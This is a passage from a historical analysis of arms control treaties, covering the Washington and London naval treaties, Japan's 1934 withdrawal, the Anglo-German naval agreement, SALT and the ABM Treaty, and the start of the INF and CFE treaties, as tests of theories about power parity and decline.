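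The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the powers competed by building more of them. In 1927 TIME counted fourteen cruisers of the new large type in the British navy, four in the Japanese and two in the American, both still under construction. The three governments met at Geneva that summer to extend the ratio to smaller ships. TIME's *Limitations Deadlock* reported that the Americans could accept either Britain's high total or Japan's low one, but that the British and Japanese were too far apart. The conference ended in August without a treaty.

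Britain, the United States and Japan reached an agreement at London in 1930. The treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936. It also removed nine more capital ships from service, which left the three fleets with fifteen, fifteen and nine respectively, an exact 5:5:3 ratio. Japan was allowed a ratio above 60% for smaller ships.

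| Type of ship | Treaty | United States (tons) | Britain (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers | 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
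| Submarines | 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan's allowance across the four ship types in the 1930 treaty came to just under 70% of the American total. Japan's admirals had wanted 70% in heavy cruisers too, and the negotiators reached a compromise through the American building schedule. The United States could have eighteen heavy cruisers but planned to finish only fifteen by 1935, and it agreed not to complete the next three before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage was 72% of that of the fifteen American ships, and would still be about 68% of the American total when the treaty expired if the sixteenth ship was finished on time. It would fall to 60% only if Japan renewed the treaty on the same terms.

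The arrangement gave Japan nearly everything its navy had asked for, but the navy's leaders still opposed it. Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief of the naval general staff, resigned after the cabinet of Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms over his objections. His supporters accused the cabinet of usurping the emperor's right to command the armed forces. The charge had some force because the constitution let the military appeal directly to the throne. Hara Kei, prime minister in 1921, had hoped that naval limits and good relations with the admirals would strengthen civilian control, as Fanning notes. In 1930 the limits had the opposite effect. Hamaguchi won ratification in October, but a nationalist shot him in November and he later died of the wound. Over the next four years, opponents of the treaties forced many of the admirals who had supported them into retirement.

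### A ratio on paper and another at sea

The United States stayed well under some of its limits. According to a 1938 newspaper analysis in Papers Past, the 1930 cruiser limits reflected ships that Japan already had, while the American cruiser fleet was still far short of its allowance eight years later. Japan had about 98,000 tons of light cruisers in 1930, against a limit of 100,450. The United States had ten modern light cruisers totaling about 70,500 tons, half of its 143,500-ton limit, and added no more until 1937. At the end of 1934, Japan had about 68,000 of its permitted 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, and the United States had about 92,000 of its 135,000. Japan therefore had more light cruiser tonnage than the United States and about 74% as much carrier tonnage, rather than the agreed 60%, and the fleets matched the agreed ratio only in battleships.

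This power shift took place while the treaties were in force, and it owed more to American inaction than to Japanese growth. It was also reversible, because in March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorised building up to treaty strength. Japan's real share would shrink again if Congress funded the ships.

Few in Tokyo seem to have expected that. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, written two days before Japan gave notice, Grew (1934) said he thought Japanese naval policy assumed that the United States would never build to its treaty limits. He attributed this assumption to the record of the two previous administrations, the apparent strength of American pacifists and the Depression, and he wanted Washington to build quickly to treaty strength. Eric Edelman, a former American defence official writing for the research institute CSBA, likewise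 argues that the failure to build to the treaty levels undermined the balance in Asia, and adds that the process of negotiating limits encouraged this failure.

### The demand for equality

At preliminary talks in London in late 1934, Japan asked for a new "common upper limit" that would let every power build up to the same total. Its ambassador in Washington, Saito Hirosi, said Japan would give up half its navy in exchange, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*. The Japanese delegates also proposed abolishing or drastically reducing battleships, aircraft carriers and large cruisers, which they called offensive, while keeping submarines.

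The underlying disagreement was about geography. Japan argued that it could not defend itself with a smaller fleet. The Americans and British replied that equal fleets would leave Japan stronger in the western Pacific, because the United States had two oceans to guard and Britain had an empire, whereas Japan could keep its whole navy at home. Removing the long-range ships would have made Japan safer still and left the Americans with little means of reaching the western Pacific. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, described the choice as one between equality of armament and equality of security, and insisted on the second.

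Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it was terminating the Washington Treaty. Under the treaty, notice from any one party by the end of that year would end the limits for all five on 31 December 1936. In an accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito wrote that Japan's basic policy was to discontinue the ratio system and that it considered keeping the treaty in force "inadmissible". He added that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly but none had agreed, and he denied that Japan intended to enlarge its navy. The Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported that senior Japanese naval officers sent the news to their squadrons by wireless amid "great rejoicings".

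An American telegram from those weeks, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, advised against making an issue of Japan's decision to leave the treaty, which it had a legal right to do. The telegram contrasted this with Japan's conduct in China, which had broken another treaty of 1922. Japan had followed the exit procedure exactly, and it stayed formally bound for two more years.

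### Clauses meant to absorb change

The naval treaties were written to allow for changing circumstances in several ways. The simplest was a fixed term. Another was the review conference. The Washington treaty entitled any party to call one if a change of circumstances materially affected its naval security, and it required a meeting after eight years to consider new technology. But a conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. A power that wanted better terms could demand them at a conference and, if that failed, wait for the treaty's term to end, as Japan did.

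The 1930 treaty added an escalator clause, which let the United States, Britain or Japan exceed its limits if it judged that new naval construction by an outside power threatened its security. That country had to announce the increase and give reasons, and the other two could then expand in proportion. No country needed the others' consent, which made the clause much more flexible than a conference. However, the clause covered only construction by countries outside the three-power limits, such as France and Italy, and offered no adjustment for changes in the relative strength of the three.

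Britain used the clause in 1936, months before the treaty expired, to keep five old cruisers due for disposal. Japan responded by keeping one of its own, the 3,120-ton Tsushima, as Saito informed Washington. Japan's claim to keep extra submarines was more contentious. Papers Past's *Japanese Navy* put it at 16,000 tons and reported an American protest. Japan then formally invoked the clause for the submarines, and in December the State Department called the outcome satisfactory to everyone, in a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian. The clause therefore worked, but only for ageing ships that the parties could have kept anyway a few weeks later.

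Japan walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936, and in March the United States, Britain and France signed the next treaty without it. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) dropped the ratios and the limits on total tonnage. It limited the size of ships and guns, and required each party to announce its building programme every year and give details of each ship four months before starting it. It was to last until the end of 1942.

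This treaty allowed its limits to change in response to countries outside it. It capped battleship guns at 14 inches, but the cap would rise to 16 if any party to the Washington treaty had failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. Japan refused, and the cap rose. Under Article 25, if an outside power built or authorised a ship over the size limits, the parties would consult for three months and could then depart from those limits as far as their security required.

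In early 1938 Washington, London and Paris heard that Japan was building battleships of 46,000 tons, as TIME reported. They asked Tokyo, which declined to say whether this was true. The clause required an actual or authorised ship, and they had only rumours. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted to having "no completely convincing evidence". Days later, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed getting round this by stating in the official note that Japan's refusal to give information left the treaty powers no alternative but to accept the reports.

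The three also disagreed about how far to go. Hull wanted no upper limit. The French, who could not establish that the ships existed, feared the effect on other European navies, according to *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*. The British wanted to keep some limit on size, partly because they had linked agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union. The Japanese ambassador in London asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The Foreign Office suggested that Japan state its maximum tonnages and gun size and declare that it had built nothing over the treaty limits and did not intend to, but this produced no result.

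On 30 June 1938 the three signed a protocol raising the limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain announced that it would stop at 40,000 for the time being. Italy joined the protocol in December.

The rumours about Japan were correct but understated the size of its ships. The Yamato, which Japan had begun in November 1937 behind screens at the Kure dockyard, displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Coe and Vaynman are right that spies could count warships, but in this case they failed to determine the ship's size. The clause kept the remaining parties under a common rule after Japan, which was outside the treaty, exceeded their limits, but it could not bring Japan back. In April, newspapers were already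 quoting Japanese naval circles as saying that larger American ships would force Japan to build larger ones too (Papers Past, *Navy Strength*).

### The Anglo-German agreement

Britain also tried a fixed ratio with Germany, another rising power. In an exchange of notes on 18 June 1935, Germany accepted a permanent limit of 35% of the British Commonwealth's naval tonnage. It could build up to 45% of the Commonwealth's submarine tonnage, or up to 100% if it decided circumstances required it.

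Germany was far below 35% of British tonnage at the time, because the Treaty of Versailles had allowed it only a small coastal fleet. Hitler had repudiated the treaty's military terms three months earlier, and German naval power was widely expected to grow. The British reasoned that a ceiling agreed in advance was better than none. The ceiling did not constrain Hitler for several years, since German shipyards could not reach it sooner, and the agreement made his rearmament respectable.

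The ratio survived the escalation of 1938. Britain and Germany signed a parallel protocol on the same day as the other one, and Cooper assured the Commons that the proportions between the two fleets would "remain exactly the same". But Germany claimed submarine equality at the end of that year, and in January 1939 Hitler approved a fleet much larger than the 35% ratio would permit. On 28 April 1939 he renounced the agreement. He gave a political reason, that Britain's guarantee to Poland was a policy of encirclement and had removed the basis of the deal. The German surface fleet was still well below its ceiling, so the limit had never had to hold back German shipbuilding.

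### Why Japan left

The commitment problem only partly explains Japan's demands in 1934. Japan had grown stronger and wanted better terms, as the theory predicts. The real balance in lighter ships had moved its way, and if Grew was right, this encouraged Japanese leaders to believe that leaving the naval treaties would do Japan little harm. But the shift does not explain how much they asked for. With about three-quarters of American carrier tonnage and three-fifths of the battleships, Japan might have demanded 70% or 80% of American strength. It demanded 100%, a level it had little hope of reaching by building. The armed forces were already due to take about 47% of the 1935-36 budget, and the national debt was approaching a year's national income. Grew concluded from these figures that Japan would never invite a naval race. He was wrong, which suggests that financial calculations like his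 did not drive the decision.

The war in China explains the hostility around Japan's exit from the naval limits better than it explains the exit itself. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and a navy that might have to keep the Americans out of China had good reason to want a larger fleet. The historian Robert Kaufman, whom Edelman cites, argues that arms limits fail without a matching political settlement. But the naval limits lasted five years after the seizure of Manchuria, and the full-scale war began in July 1937, so it cannot have ended a treaty that expired in December 1936. The war may help to explain why Japan refused to discuss its battleships in 1938.

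Japan did resent the ratio. Its official message of 1934 objected to the ratio system itself, and the concessions of 1930, including full equality in submarines, did nothing to soften the objection. But the insult of unequal status does not seem to have been the whole problem. In the autumn of 1934, British negotiators suggested acknowledging Japan's equal status in principle while each navy declared a building programme that would roughly keep the existing proportions, and the Japanese navy rejected the idea. Grew also observed that Japanese leaders had spent years stirring up the public demand for parity.

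Domestic politics explains Japan's decisions better than the naval balance does. Japan accepted 60% of American strength in battleships in 1922 and again in 1930, then rejected it in 1934. The battleship balance was the same each time, but the people making the decision had changed. In 1922 an admiral who favoured limits led the delegation, and in 1930 a civilian prime minister overruled the naval staff. By 1934 the treaty's supporters were out of office, and Grew, the American ambassador, was reporting rumours of plots by young officers to murder senior members of the government. Vaynman links domestic upheaval to the making of agreements, but in Japan it did more to end one. The hardliners' case was then easier to make because the American fleet was below its treaty limits and the United States did not seem to be trying to reach them.

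The evidence for the parity hypothesis is mixed. Openly unequal limits held for more than a decade between powers that regarded each other as likely enemies, so lasting agreement does not require equality. But inequality was the grievance that the treaty's opponents used to bring it down. It probably helped that battleships take years to build, since no party could have gained a decisive lead before the others noticed. According to Powell's theory, bargains can survive shifts this slow.

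Kato Tomosaburo's reasoning in 1921 also proved sounder than that of the men who reversed his policy. The limits had restrained the United States, which could build far more ships than Japan once it chose to. In July 1940 Congress authorised a 70% increase in the American fleet.

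## SALT and the ABM Treaty from parity to American dominance, 1969 to 2002

In May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements to limit their long-range nuclear forces. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles and had no end date. It remained in force after the Soviet Union dissolved and ended in June 2002, when the United States' withdrawal took effect.

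### How the Soviet Union caught up

The United States had a large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Richard Nixon later put the lead at ten to one. After backing down in Cuba, the Soviet Union began rapidly building up land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs).

In January 1964 the United States proposed a verified freeze on both sides' long-range nuclear weapons and missile defences. Moscow refused because a freeze would have preserved American superiority, according to Kieninger (2016) in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. President Lyndon Johnson tried again in 1967, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, kept changing the subject. Kieninger concludes that Soviet leaders wanted parity before they would negotiate.

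The Soviet Union approached parity with the United States sooner than Washington expected. In December 1966 the Pentagon thought the Soviets would have at most about 550 ICBM launchers by mid-1968, compared with 1,054 American ones. A later American estimate, described in the Nixon Foundation's *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (2016), was 900 for 1968 and 1,100 to 1,500 by 1970. According to FAS's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year.

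In June 1968 Kosygin wrote to Johnson that Moscow was ready for more concrete discussions. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969, when Nixon was president. Time's *Arms Control Another Missile Gap* reported that before the talks began, Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, said that the gap had closed, which would make it easier to limit the arms race. Nixon expected the balance to keep moving against him. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that he told his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that they had to stop the Soviets from opening a gap of their own.

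### Parity with unequal numbers

The Interim Agreement barred both sides from starting new ICBM launchers. It also capped launchers on submarines, which each side could increase to a fixed ceiling only by retiring older launchers. The Department of State (1972) gave the president these figures to submit to Congress:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
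| Submarine launchers without retiring older ones | 656 | 740 |
| Ceiling on submarine launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Ceiling on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet Union had about 38% more launchers than the United States, counting those under construction. American officials could still call this parity because the number of launchers is a poor measure of what a force can destroy. The United States was fitting its missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile strike several targets. Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, calculated that the 1,710 American missiles amounted to about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. American missiles were also more accurate, although Soviet missiles had a much greater throw weight (the payload a missile can carry).

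The agreement did not count bombers, and the United States had far more of them. *SALT II*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, reports that in late 1972 American officials put the total of missiles and heavy bombers at about 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union. Subtracting the missiles leaves roughly 490 American bombers and 140 Soviet ones.

Soviet negotiators justified their larger numbers differently. In a formal statement attached to the *Interim Agreement* (1972), they counted the submarines of America's NATO allies on the American side. They also objected to American submarine bases abroad, and said their own higher ceiling only partly made up for these disadvantages. The American delegation rejected the argument.

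The two governments therefore agreed on the numbers without agreeing on why they were fair. This made the deal easier to reach but left the balance fragile, because the agreement fixed the Soviet lead in launchers until 1977, while the American lead in warheads would last only until the Soviet Union had enough MIRVs of its own.

### Why the treaty limited defences

A missile defence can make nuclear war more likely even if its owner wants it only for protection. If one country strikes first and destroys most of its rival's missiles, a defence that could never stop a full attack might stop the few that are left, so striking first becomes more tempting. The rival can foresee this and build more missiles, or put more warheads on each, so that enough get through. The American MIRV programme, which put several warheads on a single missile, was partly a response to the defences the Soviet Union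 began building around Moscow in the 1960s. The two sides hoped that limiting defences would remove one reason for building more offensive weapons.

The ABM Treaty banned a nationwide missile defence. Each country could protect two areas, its capital and one field of ICBMs, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area each. The treaty also banned the development and testing of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to be on a country's borders and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's sensors or hide things from them. A joint commission dealt with questions about compliance.

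Either party could withdraw from the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The American delegation warned that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years could be grounds for withdrawal. The two countries had reached no such agreement by 1977, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

### Stability and advantage in one treaty

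American officials supported the treaty for different reasons. John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments can have. Disarmament means reducing arsenals and weakening the groups that promote them, stability means restricting weapons that reward an attacker, and advantage means limiting a dangerous rival more than oneself. Maurer uses the Nixon administration's records to show how the ABM Treaty combined the aims of stability and advantage.

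Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, and William Rogers, the secretary of state, thought that any missile defence would upset the balance, so they favoured a ban or very low limits. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union and expected American computing and electronics to produce a far better defence than the Soviets could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a twelve-site system called Safeguard.

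The Senate split 50-50 over the first phase of Safeguard that August, and the vice president cast the deciding vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not soon pay for all twelve sites, and then backed strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had authorised for the United States.

Their later conduct suggests that their aims had not changed. When Congress seemed willing to fund more sites, the Pentagon demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Nixon and Kissinger settled for equality because they judged that Moscow would accept nothing else. Officials who sought advantage also secured the right to keep a working base and continue research, and they insisted on the withdrawal clause, which Smith's camp and the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary. They saw the treaty as a pause until American technology and politics were ready for a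 larger defence.

According to Maurer, disarmament became an important argument for the treaty only in the 1980s, when campaigners said that limits on defences would allow deep cuts in offensive weapons. There is much less evidence on Soviet motives, but Maurer sees some reason to believe that Moscow also sought a margin of superiority.

### What each side stopped the other from building

Each side wanted to limit the competition it expected to lose. The Soviet Union, worried about American technology, proposed a treaty on missile defences alone. The United States insisted on limiting offensive weapons too, because the Soviet Union was building them much faster. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to limit both.

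The United States gained most at sea. According to *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points attributed to Kissinger's office, the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have had 80 to 85 modern ones, with more than 1,000 missiles, within five years. The agreement limited it to 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The United States gave up very little, because its next submarine system could not be ready before 1978. The notes were written to defend the agreement, but they acknowledge that the Soviet Union may not have planned to build more ICBMs anyway.

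Neither agreement limited MIRVs. Smith had proposed a ban in 1969, before either side had finished testing them. Satellites and radar could probably have detected test flights, but once a missile had passed its tests, only an inspector on the ground could tell how many warheads it carried. A ban that could be checked from a distance therefore had to come before testing was finished. Nixon and Kissinger chose to keep the American lead, and in June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the agreement had confined the competition to technology, where the United States had "a significant advantage".

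### Whether parity caused the agreements

The best evidence for the parity hypothesis is the change in Soviet behaviour. Moscow refused to negotiate in 1964 and 1967, when it was far behind, and agreed in 1968, when it had nearly caught up in ICBMs but was still behind in submarine missiles, bombers and MIRV technology. Soviet leaders apparently wanted to be near equality on the most visible measure, with the trend in their favour, before they negotiated.

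The Vietnam War mattered more than parity in the American decision to sign, because it had turned much of Congress against new weapons. Cameron finds that Nixon privately shared many of his critics' doubts about the agreements but could get nothing better while Congress opposed new programmes and the Soviet Union kept building. The United States seems to have acted as a declining power, at least in launchers, and settled before it fell further behind. Nixon also wanted a deal before the 1972 election, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter from a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze.

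Cost helps to explain the limits on defences. According to *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, both governments doubted that missile defence was worth the money, and the United States mothballed its only site in 1975. But cost explains the freeze on offensive missiles less well, since the Soviet Union was still paying to build new ones rapidly.

The opening to China came too late to explain the main bargain, which the two sides announced in May 1971, two months before Kissinger's secret trip to Beijing. Nixon's approaches to Beijing had produced little before that spring, and Cameron thinks this lack of progress was one reason Nixon pushed for a breakthrough with Moscow. Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 may have made Soviet leaders more eager to finish the negotiations.

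The parties used satellites instead of inspectors to verify compliance, which influenced what they limited because they could count silos and submarines from satellite images but not warheads. However, both countries already had reconnaissance satellites when Moscow refused the freeze in 1964, so satellites cannot explain why the talks succeeded later.

The Soviet Union became willing to talk because it was approaching parity, while the United States accepted limits largely because it could not expect to win a race in launchers. The case supports both the parity and decline hypotheses, since each side was ahead in different areas.

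### Equal numbers and Soviet MIRVs

The unequal ceilings drew objections in Washington almost immediately. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted détente, proposed an amendment asking the president to ensure that no future treaty held American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate passed it by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972, according to Michael Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). A newspaper editorial in the Congressional Record (1972) says the White House supported the amendment.

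Jackson had in mind equal numbers of launchers, with an allowance for throw weight. American officials continued to deny that they had accepted inferiority. One official argued in a 1973 briefing, published by the research archive CVCE (2003), that the Interim Agreement had frozen both sides at levels they had already reached or could foresee reaching during its term. But Jackson's amendment made it politically difficult to trade a Soviet lead in one weapon for an American lead in another, as the Interim Agreement had done.

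The American lead in MIRVs was also shrinking. In May 1973 the United States proposed to freeze MIRVs on ICBMs, which would have left it with about 350 such missiles and the Soviet Union with none. Moscow made no substantive reply. Like the freeze proposed in 1964, this one would have made an American lead permanent just as the Soviet Union was about to catch up. The Soviet Union successfully tested its first MIRV in August 1973, began deploying them the next year, and then added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger had underestimated the speed of the Soviet programme and made the strategic balance less stable by refusing a ban.

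The Pentagon feared that large, accurate Soviet missiles with several warheads each could destroy most American ICBMs in a surprise attack. This fear shaped its demands in the next round of talks, SALT II, but others in Washington thought it exaggerated. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered such an attack extremely difficult. Kissinger asked why vulnerable ICBMs mattered if submarines and bombers could survive.

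In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok. Each side could have 2,400 missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Jackson wanted Congress to send the deal back for renegotiation. Kissinger replied that the United States would first need an expensive build-up to give Moscow a reason to accept lower ceilings, as a newspaper in Papers Past reported.

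President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979 with somewhat lower ceilings. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. Both sides still said they would broadly keep to its terms. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but he supported a pledge not to undercut SALT as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, according to the Washington Times. He abandoned this policy in 1986. By then the treaty's limits had influenced both arsenals for seven years without being legally binding, which suggests that each government still preferred them to an open arms race.

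### The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

In the 1980s the Reagan administration tried to loosen the ABM Treaty's limits without leaving it. It argued that the treaty allowed it to test new kinds of missile defence, including weapons in space, for its Strategic Defense Initiative. The technology was not ready, and the treaty was still in place when Reagan left office.

After the Soviet collapse in 1991, Russia still had roughly as many long-range nuclear weapons as the United States, but the United States was far ahead in wealth and missile-defence technology and expected to stay ahead. By the late 1990s, many longtime supporters of a large American missile defence thought the technology was ready for serious testing, and they worried about the missile programmes of smaller hostile states. President Bill Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty to permit a limited national defence, but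 Russia refused.

President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001. He said the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from future missile attacks by terrorists or "rogue" states (American Presidency Project, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). According to the Arms Control Association, the US government said in its formal notice that some countries and groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and that some had recently shown they were ready to use such weapons against the United States. When the withdrawal took effect, Bush (2002) said in *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* that the task was now to deploy defences against limited attacks.

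None of these reasons concerned a Russian violation or a growing Russian threat. The concern about other countries was real but does not fully explain the decision. Maurer argues that the treaty's more competitive supporters had also planned for withdrawal in 1972. They accepted limits while Congress would not pay for a large missile defence, but kept the research and the exit clause that their successors later used.

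Russia's first reaction was mild. Putin (2001) called the U.S. decision to withdraw from the treaty a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to penetrate missile defences. The White House welcomed this assurance in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) and pointed to both countries' plans for deep cuts in offensive weapons.

START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on ICBMs, but Russia had made its ratification conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II. The announcement removed no existing limit, because START II had never entered into force, but it left Russia free to keep the missiles best able to overwhelm a defence.

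In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons as an answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the defences that followed, including a heavy ICBM called Sarmat, a manoeuvring hypersonic glider called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. The withdrawal was probably not the only cause, since Soviet designers had begun work on gliders in the 1980s. The United States then had only 44 interceptors on its own territory to defend against long-range missiles, far too few to stop a full Russian attack. But Russian planners had to consider what it might build over the coming decades, which no treaty limited any more.

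The episode fits Fearon's account of the commitment problem. As the United States grew stronger relative to Russia, it asked for better terms, and it withdrew from the treaty when Russia refused. Moscow could do little at the time to punish the withdrawal. But the treaty had already survived ten years of American dominance. A new president and the attacks of September 2001 help explain why the United States withdrew when it did.

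The United States still accepted some limits on its nuclear forces. In May 2002 Bush and Putin signed a treaty to reduce each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. Bush had already announced cuts to that level, so the treaty required little more of the United States. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, restricted missile defenses, which the United States wanted to expand and in which it was ahead.

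## INF, CFE and START, made during Soviet decline

Between 1987 and 1991 the Soviet Union signed three arms control treaties with the West, and two of them required it to give up far more weapons than its rivals. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missile that the Soviet Union had more of. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 set equal ceilings on tanks and other heavy equipment, and the Soviet Union had the most to cut. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991 reduced both superpowers' long-range nuclear forces by similar amounts. None of these limits binds Russia or the United States today, and START I's successor, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

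### What was declining

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had about 40,000 nuclear warheads and the world's largest tank force, but it was struggling to pay for them. The CIA roughly estimated that Soviet output had grown by about 5% a year in the 1960s but by only about 2% in the early 1980s, and that the armed forces took 15 to 17% of output, compared with about 6% in the United States. The official Soviet military budget was about 20 billion roubles until May 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader since 1985, admitted to spending 77 billion. The price of oil, which earned much of the country's foreign currency, fell by about half in 1986.

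Shortly before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that without concessions the country would be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength" and would lose it, according to notes quoted by Holloway. But after the summit, the leadership listed among the Americans' errors the belief that an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. Gorbachev had some reason to exaggerate before the summit, because he wanted colleagues to accept concessions, and the leadership had some reason to sound confident after the talks failed.

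Gorbachev expected to lose the next round of the arms race, but he did not expect permanent decline. He hoped that a calmer world would free money for reforms and that the economy would recover. Some American officials feared a Soviet recovery. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, warned Reagan in November 1987 that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space and that Soviet aims had not changed. This implied that the Soviet Union might later disown agreements it had signed while weak.

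### The INF Treaty

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe but not the mainland United States. The United States had no land-based missiles of similar range in Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles there from 1983, and to offer Moscow talks in the meantime. Savranskaya and Blanton emphasise in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* how closely Soviet and NATO planning influenced each other.

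Reagan proposed the "zero option" in November 1981. NATO would cancel its planned missile deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles, so Moscow would have traded existing weapons for planned ones. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan to propose it, partly because a hawkish administration had to appear interested in arms control to get Congress to fund new weapons. The Soviet Union refused. In 1982 the two chief negotiators privately sketched a compromise that would have let each side keep 75 launchers in Europe, but both governments rejected it. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

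In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Declassified records show that many American officials considered this propaganda, but that Reagan welcomed it (National Security Archive, 2016). At Reykjavik the two leaders nearly agreed on medium-range missiles, but Gorbachev would not agree to a deal without limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. Reagan complained about this linkage in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian).

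Gorbachev dropped the linkage within five months. At a Politburo meeting on 26 February 1987, recorded in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, he said the talks were heading for a dead end. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested removing the SS-20s from the package, though he called this a step backwards. Two days later Gorbachev offered a separate treaty. He then agreed to scrap the SS-23, a new shorter-range missile, according to declassified documents summarised by History News Network.

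The INF Treaty, signed on 8 December 1987, banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to *Milestones*, a State Department history, it was the first treaty between the two countries that required them to destroy existing weapons. They finished destroying the banned missiles by June 1991.

| Missiles destroyed | United States | Soviet Union |
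|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 677 | 889 |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 169 | 957 |
| Total | 846 | 1,846 |

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than two missiles for every one the United States destroyed. Most of the difference was in shorter-range missiles, which Reagan's 1981 offer had not required the Soviet Union to scrap. Each side also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other country for thirteen years. Soviet negotiators made most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), although a declining power might be expected to resist inspectors because it has more weakness to hide.

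### Equal ceilings for unequal armies

In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and remove 10,000 tanks from Europe, without asking for anything in return. The CFE Treaty, which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, went much further. It set equal weapons ceilings for the two alliances between the Atlantic and the Urals, and limited any one country's share of its alliance's total.

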